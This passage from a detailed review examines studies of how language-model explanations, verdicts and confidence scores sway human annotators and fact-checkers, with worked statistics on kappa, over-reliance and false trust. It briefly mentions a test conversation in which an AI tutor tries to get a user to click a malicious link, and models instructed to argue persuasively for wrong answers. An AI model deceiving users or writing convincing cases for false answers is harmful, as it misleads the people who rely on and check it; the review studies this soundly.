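The last row is the most informative because it compares the same people with and without explanations. With explanations, their majority label matched the model's on 17 more posts out of 200, but they gave only 11 more "sponsored" labels out of 800. They must therefore have changed their answers in both directions, as they would if they followed the model's reasoning on each post. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards the model's predictions, though seeing the same posts twice might also have changed some answers.

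The jump among the legal experts is the largest in the table but the least trustworthy. The two experts who saw explanations agreed with each other on only 83% of the posts, and any disagreement between two annotators is a tie. For their "majority" label to match the model on 92% of the posts, at least 18 ties must have counted as matches, so the figure depends on how the researchers broke ties.

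The researchers had also told GPT-3.5 to favour "sponsored" when in doubt, because they wanted to catch undisclosed advertising. When annotators saw the explanations, the share of posts they labelled as sponsored rose from 54.6% to 59.8%. The instruction may therefore have influenced annotators through the explanations, even though they saw neither the instruction nor the model's label.

The extra "sponsored" labels may have been right. Law students had labelled the same posts in an earlier project, using somewhat different definitions, and their labels suggested that about 65% were sponsored. But the new study had no ground truth for the difficult posts. Its only direct test of accuracy used posts with an open disclosure such as "#ad", where explanations yielded a gain of only one post. Unanimous agreement rose by eight percentage points, and seven of the eight people who saw explanations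 felt more confident, but neither result shows that the labels became more accurate.

All eight people found the highlighted words helpful, but only three found the reasoning helpful. The influence may therefore have come mainly from drawing attention to a brand name or a hashtag. A much simpler model could do that, as the bar charts in the income experiment did.

### How seven changed labels can transform kappa

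In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) used another safeguard: annotators labelled everything before they saw any reasoning. Four annotators per task read 500 utterances from conversations. In one task they marked the sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and in the other they decided whether the speaker was expressing an opinion. They did not know a second round would follow.

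In the second round, the labellers read a language model's step-by-step analysis of each utterance, along with examples the model had made up for each label. They did not see the model's answer. They were told to change a label only if the analysis showed them something they had missed or clarified a borderline case.

Average kappa between annotators rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions. Yet the annotators revised only 0.74% of their sentiment labels and 1.05% of their opinion labels. The researchers conclude that the reasoning resolved a few ambiguous cases and did not change most judgements.

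So few revisions can raise kappa that far only if almost all the utterances carry the same label. To see why, write kappa as 1 − d/D, where d is the share of items on which two annotators disagree and D is the share on which they would disagree by chance. One revision can remove at most one disagreement. Two annotators give two labels per item, so revising a share r of the labels can lower d by at most 2r. (The limit is the same for the average over pairs of four annotators.) If D stays about the same between rounds, then

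D ≤ 2r / (rise in kappa)

For sentiment, this gives a D of at most 2 × 0.0074 / 0.22, or about 0.067, so two annotators choosing at random, each with their usual mix of labels, would disagree on fewer than 7% of utterances. If the most common label has a share s, D is at least 2s(1 − s), so s must be at least 96%. For opinions, D is at most 0.175, so the most common label must cover at least 90% of utterances.

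An invented example with two annotators and 500 utterances comes close to the reported sentiment result:

| | Before the reasoning | After the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "neutral" | 479 | 482 |
| Both say "negative" | 13 | 17 |
| They disagree | 8 | 1 |
| Observed agreement | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Kappa rises greatly after revisions to only seven of the 1,000 labels (0.7%), each for a different utterance, while raw agreement rises by only 1.4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce agreement on 93% of the utterances, so each of the few remaining disagreements has a large effect on kappa.

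The paper doesn't give the distribution of labels, so readers can't confirm that it was this lopsided. If the three sentiments had been equally common, the same rise in kappa would have required the annotators to revise at least 7.3% of their labels, about ten times the reported rate. So a misplaced decimal point could also explain the sentiment figures, but that is a guess. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava advise caution about the near-perfect kappa because the dataset was small and the setting controlled.

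The experiment also had no group that reviewed their labels a second time without seeing any reasoning. People who reread 500 utterances will notice some of their own slips, and correcting them raises agreement. If only a few labels changed, rereading alone could account for a good part of the effect.

### What hiding the label can prevent

Hiding the label stops people from accepting it without reading anything, which is easy when the suggestions are on the screen, as in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. An annotator who sees only reasons has to read them and work out what they imply, and that extra thought may be valuable. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three experiments on whether people learn from an AI's advice while making difficult decisions. In the third, people who saw an explanation without a recommendation, and had to reach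 their own decision, decided more accurately and learned more. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that these people engaged more deeply with the explanation because they needed it to reach an answer.

This is the best evidence for hiding the label, because it concerns accuracy and not just agreement. It also shows why the quality of the reasoning matters. People who think hard about an explanation and remember it will carry its content, including any mistakes, into later decisions.

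Hiding the label does not make the reasoning neutral. A model that has chosen the label "sponsored" will normally mention the discount code and leave out the signs that the influencer was only being friendly. If anchoring works by selective search, hiding the label may leave most of the mechanism in place. It could even make the influence harder to notice, because annotators who reach the model's answer from the facts it selected may feel that the conclusion was their own.

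One way to deal with a one-sided argument is to show arguments for both answers. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024) tested this with people checking factual claims, and found that contrasting explanations from a language model reduced over-reliance, but people did not do significantly better with them than with a search engine. Giving people both the search results and the model's explanations was no better than giving them the search results alone. For annotators who can understand the evidence, then, showing it without the model's reasoning may be enough.

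### What judging first can protect

In *ReasonScaffold*, annotators label each item before seeing the model's reasoning and can revise the label afterwards. The main benefit of the two rounds is that the reasoning can't have affected the first label. The project can count how many labels changed, ask a third person about those items, and go back to the first labels if the reasoning turns out to be poor. It couldn't do any of this if it recorded only the labels given after annotators saw the reasoning.

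A record of people's first labels helps only if the project uses it. If the project keeps only the revised labels, its dataset contains whatever influence the reasoning had, just as it would if people had seen the reasoning from the start. People may have resisted the reasoning more because they had already chosen an answer, but that could preserve wrong first answers as well as right ones.

The model can also influence the labels before anyone sees an item. In *WhoSaidIt*, a project of the language-learning company Duolingo, annotators judged first, but they followed guidelines that GPT-4o had helped to write. The model analysed sample sentences and proposed cues that mark a speaker as, for example, an adult. Language experts then reviewed these proposals and combined them into common rules. The old guidelines were vague enough to need replacing, and the experts could reject bad suggestions.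 But if they had missed a poor rule, every annotator would have applied it and made the same mistake, even in their independent first judgements.

The project's quality control has a similar weakness. A senior expert reviewed a random selection of labels and also some of those on which the annotator and a model disagreed. Checking disagreements is an efficient way to find errors. But every label has only two possible values, so whenever the expert overturns an annotator in a disagreement, the new label matches the model's. Only the random checks can catch mistakes that the annotator and the model share. Duolingo reduced this bias towards the model by keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

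He and colleagues recommend that people label 50 to 100 items by hand before writing instructions for a model. The tool could then hide those labels and show only how well the model matches them, so that the examples don't restrict the person's thinking too much. In their own experiment, these labels would have recorded each person's judgements before they read any explanations. Comparing them with the final grades would have shown how far those judgements had changed and whether they had moved closer to GPT-4o's. It would not have shown whether the change was a mistake, since people can have good reasons to change their minds after reading a few hundred tweets.

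### When annotators converge

Agreement rose in all three studies of written reasoning, but none of them can show that the labels became more accurate. In the invented example, the two annotators initially disagreed on eight utterances. Because there were only two possible labels, one annotator was right about each utterance and the other was wrong. When one of them switches, both end up right or both end up wrong. The dataset gains seven correct labels if the reasoning points to the right answer on all seven utterances they settle, and loses seven if it points to the wrong answer on all of them. Kappa is 0.97 in both cases.

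The labels therefore improve only if the reasoning is right on more than half of the disputed items. A model's general accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on these items, because items that divide people are probably hard for the model too. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava report that their model's probabilities matched the annotators' consensus well, with a Brier score of 0.09 for sentiment (the average squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better). But if at least 96% of the utterances really had the same label, always predicting that label with complete certainty would score 0.07 or better. The model could therefore score well even if it were useless on the few disputed utterances.

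They also argue that anchoring would have pushed labels in one direction, whereas their annotators changed some labels from negative to positive and others from positive to negative. That would be a good argument if the anchor were the same for every item, like the number on a wheel of fortune. But a model's reasoning supports different labels for different utterances, so an annotator who always followed it would also make changes both ways, as the four people who labelled the Instagram posts twice seem to have done. A better test is whether the revised labels moved towards the model's answers. The researchers had those answers but do not report the comparison. They acknowledge that they didn't measure anchoring directly and that the reasoning may have given annotators a shared bias.

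Even when annotators move towards the model's label, its explanation could have drawn their attention to something real in the text. To test this without a ground truth, an experimenter could show half of the annotators an argument for one label on each disputed item, and the other half an argument for the other label. The two halves should give similar answers if the arguments mainly help people see what is in the text. If the arguments mainly persuade them, annotators should agree closely within each half but disagree with the other half.

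## Fact-checking raters who see only the model's uncertain cases

Fact-checking usually has a firm ground truth for difficult items, which the studies of written reasoning lacked. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers judge, at Google DeepMind's request, whether an AI system's sentences were accurate, and counted how often each kind of help led the workers to the wrong answer. The study also resembles active learning because it concentrates on the sentences where the checking model was least confident.

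### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the ground truth.

The checking model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to work in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
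2. It searches the web for information on each claim.
3. It copies out the most relevant quotes, which the researchers call evidence.
4. It explains whether the quotes support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

A program runs the model 50 times on each sentence and discards outputs that break the required format, which leaves about 33 on average. The most common verdict among these is the model's answer, and the share of outputs with that verdict is its confidence. The program sends every sentence with a confidence of 0.62 or lower to people. For example, the model's answer stands if 30 of 33 verdicts are "accurate" (a confidence of 0.91), but people see the sentence if only 20 are (0.61).

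This is confidence-based routing. Like uncertainty sampling, it sends people the items the model is least certain about, but their labels replace the model's answers instead of training the model.

| Sentences | Number | Model right | People right, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| Confidence 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

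In this round, 475 workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, judged the uncertain sentences without help from the model. Their individual answers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote on each sentence raised that to 80.6%. The model's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower on these sentences than on the others, while the majority's was only nine points lower. Using the model's answers for the other 1,638 sentences and people's for these 280 gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences.

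### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though it was less accurate on them than the people were. The researchers split a pool of workers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output. Everyone could search the web.

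The table shows how often individual annotators were right on the 280 uncertain sentences. The approximate figures are estimates from the published averages and regression coefficients.

| What annotators saw | All 280 | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
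| Verdict | No clear change | 78% or more | 53–57% |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | 78% or more | about 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | about 46% |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The last column comes close to separating the effect of the label from that of its explanation. A wrong verdict on its own lowered accuracy by roughly four to eight points, which could be chance. When the verdict came with evidence and reasoning, accuracy fell by about 16 points (p < 0.001). Adding the explanation therefore seems to have reduced accuracy at least as much as the label did alone, although the researchers compared each group only with the unassisted one and did not test this difference directly. Reasoning without a verdict also lowered accuracy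 by roughly four to eight points, so the combination appears to reduce accuracy the most.

Adding a confidence score to a bare verdict also produced significant over-reliance (p = 0.042), even though every score was low. Annotators may have read "65%" as a recommendation when the researchers meant it as a warning. But the estimated loss was barely larger than the largest loss a bare verdict might have caused, so the score may have made little difference.

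Jain and colleagues count over-reliance only when people with help do worse than people without it on the same sentences. This is stricter than the usual definition, which also counts mistakes that people would have made anyway. Annotators still over-relied on the output, even though the display repeatedly warned them that it could be misleading.

The full explanation also raised accuracy the most when the verdict was right, by about 15 points on roughly 170 sentences. It lowered accuracy by about 16 points on the other 110, where the verdict was wrong, so the overall gain was small and could be due to chance. Evidence alone raised accuracy less when the verdict was right but did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. It was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023).

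That result deserves some caution because it was one of nine comparisons, and evidence alone was not significantly better overall than the full explanation. The harm from showing raters a wrong verdict with reasons is better established than the benefit of showing them evidence alone.

Money didn't prevent the harm either. Jain and colleagues offered a far larger bonus than the one in the emissions study, doubling people's hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the model got wrong, unassisted people scored 67% when offered this bonus and 61% without it. When both groups were offered the bonus, people shown the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did far worse on those sentences than unassisted people.

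The two opposed outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't, neither helped nor misled annotators. Annotators may have ignored them because they contained twice as much text as any other display and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

### What happened as annotators gained practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with 264 people to collect enough answers for majority votes. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, and majorities were right on 84.5%. Combined with the model's answers on the other sentences, this gave a team accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the team with unassisted people and 87.7% for the model alone.

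Some of the two-point gain over unassisted people probably came from practice. Anyone from the earlier rounds could join the repeat, while the unassisted answers came from the first round. In a later round with the same pool, unassisted individuals were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The team reached 90.5% with it and 90.3% without it. The display with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

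The earlier formula predicts this. When the model is right on 60.5% of the items shown, an annotator who is right 67.3% of the time will break even if the display raises the adoption of right predictions about 1.3 times as much as the adoption of wrong ones. For an annotator who is right 74.1% of the time, the ratio has to be about 1.9. The same display can therefore become harmful as annotators become more accurate.

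In the income experiment, by contrast, explanations harmed the annotators who knew least. Both results can be true, because that experiment measured the effect of adding reasons to a label, while this one compared the whole display with no help. The later round doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because people who keep returning to a task may have been better at it from the start, and some had worked on other teams' fact-checking projects. Whether or not practice explains the result, a project that tests a display on newcomers can't assume that it will still help the people who stay.

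### When evidence does better than an argument

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* had already reported in 2023 that language-model explanations could make fact-checking worse. In its experiment, 80 crowd workers each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Workers who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% for those who also saw ten Wikipedia passages and 74% for those who instead saw an explanation from GPT-3.5 that included its verdict. Workers took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

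These averages combine cases where the explanations helped with cases where they hurt. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly, and on those its explanations raised people's accuracy to 87%. When it was wrong, people who saw its explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% without any help. They usually said they trusted the explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted a source, or because they knew nothing about the subject.

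Contrasting explanations, one for each answer, were a partial remedy. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. At those rates, contrasting explanations improve overall accuracy only if the model is right on fewer than about 60% of claims. Part of their success also depended on GPT-3.5's limitations, which gave people clues that a more capable model would give less often. About 27% of the comments on how people had decided described cases where both explanations ended up supporting the same answer, because GPT-3.5 couldn't make a case for the other.

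Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared passages and explanations more cleanly, because everyone saw the model's label. Their 162 participants checked answers that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. Alongside each answer, one group saw the full article, another saw three passages chosen by a keyword-matching formula, and the third saw a language model's explanation. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

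People accepted 86.5% of the answers when they saw explanations and 64.7% when they saw passages. Their overall accuracy was 80.8% with explanations and 83.1% with passages, so they must have accepted about 60% and 19% of the wrong answers, respectively. The test was harsh because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer for correctness.

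The three studies allow a rough comparison between showing people evidence and showing them explanations that include or support a verdict. Each figure is the share of items that people judged correctly. The figures for Irons and colleagues are calculated from their averages.

| Study | Evidence, model right | Evidence, model wrong | Explanation, model right | Explanation, model wrong | Evidence is better if the model is right on fewer than |
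|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 79% | 64% | 86% | 45% | 74% |
| *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* | 79% | 54% | 87% | 35% | 70% |
| Irons and colleagues | 84% | 81% | 98% | 40% | 74% |

For the sentences from Gemini, the explanation gains about 6.7 points over evidence when the model is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong. The gains and losses balance when the model is right on 19 / (19 + 6.7) of the items, or roughly 74%, which is the figure in the last column. The three thresholds are probably close partly by luck, since the tasks differed and some groups were small. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if the model were right more or less often.

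Still, it suggests why a display that works on a random sample can fail in active learning, where the model's accuracy on the selected items may be well below the threshold. Jain and colleagues found that some displays with a verdict outperformed evidence alone on sentences where the model was more confident, but the model was so accurate on those sentences that projects would gain little by asking people to check them.

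Explanations may do less harm when people can easily check them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a model's verdicts on eight claims, with two source documents they could open on the same screen. People chose to use the model's wrong verdicts 36% of the time without a written explanation, and 32% or 39% of the time with one, depending on its type. These differences were not significant.

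The explanations did make people read less. Among people who saw an explanation, 55–57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. The task may also have encouraged caution, because people could answer "do more research" instead of choosing a label. In the 2023 experiment, where people had to choose, those who saw the passages and an explanation were right on 43% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages.

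### Two candidate answers

Routing worked less well on a wider range of tasks in another project Jain directed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested it on questions about science, obscure facts and long stories, and on conversations in which an AI system might be deceiving its user. On 952 test items, GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing method reached 69.3%.

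People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. In the conversations about deception, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Sending people only the uncertain cases misses the mistakes the model makes with confidence, just as uncertainty sampling never selected the hospital reminders in the spam example.

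Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on the lowest-confidence items by showing 46 people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

The 61% can't be the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions, because people who adopted a suggestion on those items were right 22% of the time. Some must have chosen the other suggestion, which was sometimes correct, instead of the model's wrong answer. About 48% of answers were therefore both suggested and wrong. That figure includes wrong answers people would have given without seeing any suggestion.

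The researchers call the pattern over-reliance because the suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Careful people might produce the same pattern, because the correct answer is always on the screen when the model's main answer is right. When the main answer is wrong, the correct one appears only if it is the other suggestion. The pattern also wouldn't count as over-reliance in the DeepMind study, since people did no worse with the suggestions than without them.

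Individual items provide better evidence of harm. On 15 of them, both suggestions were wrong and so was the majority of assisted raters, although the unassisted majority had been right. Eight of these were factual lookups, which take some effort to check. Xu and colleagues think a suggestion tempts people to skip tedious work they could have done correctly.

They also suspect that people anchored on the first suggestion, because the correct answer came second on some items that people got wrong. But the model may have tended to list its stronger answer first, in which case it was sensible to favour it. Showing the suggestions in random order would help settle this. The study also had no group that saw the two answers without explanations, so we can't tell whether the answers or the explanations influenced people.

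### When the model also picks the evidence

A verdict gives annotators an answer to move towards, and reasoning gives them a way to interpret the facts that supports it. When annotators see only a quote, they have to interpret it themselves. Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation, which found that systems that gather information usually help people, while systems that recommend decisions can make them worse at noticing errors.

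Quotes may also contain fewer of the model's mistakes than its reasoning does. In the DeepMind study, a program checked that each quote appeared word for word in the search results, but nothing comparable checked the reasoning. If the model found good sources and then misread them, hiding its reasoning would remove the error and leave the good sources. The evidence might then do no harm only because it was sound, and misleading evidence could still sway people.

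However, the model had chosen the quotes, and a biased selection can mislead even when every quote is accurate. When the model's verdict was wrong, the quotes came from the same output as that verdict, but people who saw them were still right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help. This is encouraging, though the sample was small and the true effect could be a loss of about six points. Annotators could also open all the search results, including those the model hadn't quoted, and look further on the web, a protection that someone who sees only the chosen quotes doesn't have.

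*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019) tests biased selection more directly. Models picked sentences from a passage to support assigned answers, and people then answered the question from those sentences alone. On one set of questions, people were right 75.0% of the time with one model's sentences and 83.8% with another's, compared with 79.1% when sentences were chosen only for their similarity to the question. Right answers were easier for the models to support than wrong ones, perhaps because a real passage offers little support for a false answer. But models picked sentences for every answer, so people also saw evidence for the right one, which a single model's selection might not include.

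People can also misjudge claims when the evidence leaves out facts. In the 2023 experiment, the Wikipedia passages lacked some of the necessary facts for 18.5% of the claims, and people who relied on them did much worse on those claims. One person wrongly accepted a claim that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times, even though the passages didn't settle the number and the person reported finding only a couple of tours in them. Missing facts can make people reject right answers too. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people with three passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those with the full article.

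A model that chooses which questions people consider can leave out even more. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each item into smaller questions, refer the ones it was unsure of to people, and combine the results into a final answer. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The model produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method got all 17 of the low-confidence test items about deception wrong, while the majority answer from people working without help was right on nine.

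## People who cannot check the answer: hard science problems

Someone judging a physics calculation may have only the model's own reasons to go on, whereas a fact-checker who doubts a sentence can search the web. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer should therefore be most dangerous when people can't check it. To create this situation, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people who had finished secondary school to judge a language model's answers to problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but few could solve the problems.

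### Eight problems and five displays

Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out long working before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants first rated whether they could solve the problem, then saw R1's answer and decided whether it was correct. Each correct decision earned 25 cents on top of a $3 fee. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

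- The answer-only group saw the problem and R1's answer.
- The trace group also saw R1's full working.
- The summary group saw that working condensed by another model to under 250 words.
- The argument-in-favour group saw a case for the answer. A different DeepSeek model, V3, wrote it under instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.
- The two-sided group saw V3's reasons why the answer might be right, followed by its reasons why it might be wrong.

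Everyone saw R1's answer, so the design isolates the effect of the explanation. But the displays also differed in length and in which model wrote them, so it is hard to attribute any difference to the type of explanation alone.

People who can't solve a problem can sometimes check the answer. One question asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47. Deriving this takes a symmetry trick and two rounds of integration by parts. But x² cos x stays below 0.56 over this range, and dividing it by 1 + eˣ makes it smaller. The range is 3.14 wide, so the integral must be below 1.8, and the other three options were all above 4. Participants might also have looked for help online, which the researchers could not rule out. Few people seem to have done either, because the answer-only group was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than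 guessing.

### Two ways to count misplaced trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They separately report the share of wrong answers that people accept.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
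| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The two measures can move in opposite directions. The answer-only group accepted 110 answers, of which 52 (47%) were wrong, while the argument-in-favour group accepted 132, of which 58 (44%) were wrong. False trust was lower with the argument, even though people accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, because their acceptance of right answers was higher by a wider margin.

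The right measure depends on what a project does with rejected answers. If it throws them away and trains on the rest, false trust is the error rate of its dataset. If someone relabels the rejected answers, the project needs to know how many wrong answers the first annotator accepted, and false trust doesn't give that number. False trust also depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If R1 had been right on 90% of the problems, and the two-sided group had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates it actually did, false trust would have been 7% instead of 41%.

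Palod and colleagues report both acceptance rates, which the income experiment did not break down by annotators' knowledge.

### More acceptance, mostly of right answers

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people a reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points compared with showing the answer alone, and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Showing an argument in favour of the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8 points. These figures don't support a claim as strong as the one in the abstract, which says that traces and arguments in favour are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

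In their introduction, the researchers also write that these explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. In their results, however, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answers. They suggest that participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped somewhat.

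Two-sided arguments had the best record on wrong answers. The two-sided and answer-only groups each accepted 110 of 192 answers (one person seems to be missing from each group), but the two-sided group accepted 45 wrong answers and the answer-only group accepted 52. So the warning that an answer might be incorrect didn't just make people more suspicious of everything. Still, the improvement is only seven answers. The researchers call the two-sided display the only one that helped with both right and wrong answers, but the summary also helped with both, by smaller margins.

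### What the significance tests compare

The paper's tests all compare the two-sided group with another group. None compares an explanation in favour of the answer with the answer alone, which would be needed to show that such explanations create false trust.

Two of the tests on people's judgements were significant. The two-sided group judged more answers correctly than the answer-only group (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high in the argument-in-favour group as in the two-sided group (p = 0.017). The two-sided group did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than the answer-only group (p = 0.156).

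Even the two significant results look doubtful. A simple comparison of the counts gives p-values of about 0.15 and 0.12, and the simple 95% interval in the paper's appendix for the difference in correct judgements runs from −2.6 to +17.0 points. The regressions that gave the smaller p-values appear to understate the uncertainty. With 96 yes-or-no judgements in one group and 100 in the other, the standard error of the log odds ratio can't be below √(4/96 + 4/100), or 0.29, but the published interval for the odds ratio of 1.73 implies a standard error of 0.23. Some approximate methods of fitting these models produce intervals that are too narrow, which may have happened here.

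### What eight items can show

Eight judgements reveal little about how much any one person knows. Someone who guesses every time has about a one in seven chance of getting at least six right, so a group of 25 guessers would typically include three or four who looked knowledgeable.

Each group made about 100 judgements on wrong answers. Even if these were all independent, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points. The 3.8-point rise in wrong acceptances has a 95% interval from roughly −10 to +18, so the study can't rule out that an argument in favour does as much harm as the 16-point loss Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking. It would have needed nearly four times as many people to detect a ten-point difference.

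The choice of problems adds to the uncertainty. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and R1 had got two of those wrong. Each of these two supplied a quarter of a group's judgements on wrong answers. If V3 wrote an unusually convincing argument for one of them, and acceptance of that answer rose by 40 points, the group's acceptance rate for wrong answers would rise by ten points, nearly the whole gap between the argument-in-favour and two-sided groups. The other four problems varied from person to person, which makes the results less dependent on a few odd problems but means that the groups didn't judge quite the same material.

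### People who couldn't solve the problem

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Palod and colleagues report accuracy and false trust at each level, and together with the overall totals these determine the acceptance rates:

| | Answer only | Argument in favour | Trace | Summary | Two-sided |
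|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Couldn't solve it** | | | | | |
| Right answers accepted | 55% | 72% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 61% | 65% | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| **Might solve it with time** | | | | | |
| Right answers accepted | 50% | 72% | 79% | 60% | 61% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55% | 53% | 55% | 58% | 33% |

Each percentage comes from only 29 to 58 judgements, so most of the differences could be chance. When people couldn't solve the problem, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation and between 51.2% and 58.9% with one. Unlike the interaction in the income experiment, these results don't suggest that explanations harm people with little knowledge. The argument in favour helped least, and it was the only display with which these people accepted more wrong answers than the answer-only group did.

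The experiments may have produced different results because people who are guessing have little accuracy to lose. Unassisted annotators in the income experiment did better than guessing, so a bad explanation could replace a sensible judgement with a worse one. A school-leaver faced with an integral they cannot solve has no such judgement to replace, and will benefit from an explanation that contains even a weak clue. The experiments also measured knowledge differently, since Palod and colleagues used people's own ratings of each problem instead of a practice test.

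Two-sided arguments seem to have protected only people with some idea of how to solve the problem. These people accepted 15 of 45 wrong answers, compared with 26 of 47 in the answer-only group. People who couldn't solve the problem at all accepted 61% of the wrong answers, whether they saw two-sided arguments or only the answer. Palod and colleagues write that two-sided arguments help most, and produce the least false trust, when people aren't confident that they can solve a problem. That fits the results at the middle level of familiarity, but at the lowest level the trace gave higher accuracy than two-sided arguments (58.9% against 56.7%) and lower false trust (43.9% against 45.9%). People plausibly need some knowledge of the subject to weigh two technical arguments.

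People who said they knew the solution immediately did best with the answer alone, judging 80.0% of answers correctly, against about 72% across the four groups with explanations. This is limited support for the idea that experts don't need explanations, because the groups with explanations made only 61 such judgements in total. These people had also followed a different procedure, giving their own answer before seeing R1's. Some of them were overconfident, and those in the answer-only group accepted seven of the 18 wrong answers they saw.

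### Which flaws a reader can notice

After each judgement, participants who saw explanations said whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the arguments in favour but only 56.5% of the traces, although the traces were R1's actual working and V3 wrote the arguments afterwards.

People accepted 86.7% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. Palod and colleagues think that finding a trace helpful leads people to believe the answer. The decision could also have influenced the rating, because people rated the trace after deciding, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it. People called the trace unhelpful for 49 of the 100 wrong answers and 38 of the 100 right ones. They may have noticed signs that some answers were wrong, but the difference is small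 enough to be chance.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested more directly which flaws people notice. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short moral scenario and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. They had left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to remove a necessary step, add a contradiction or invent a detail.

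| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

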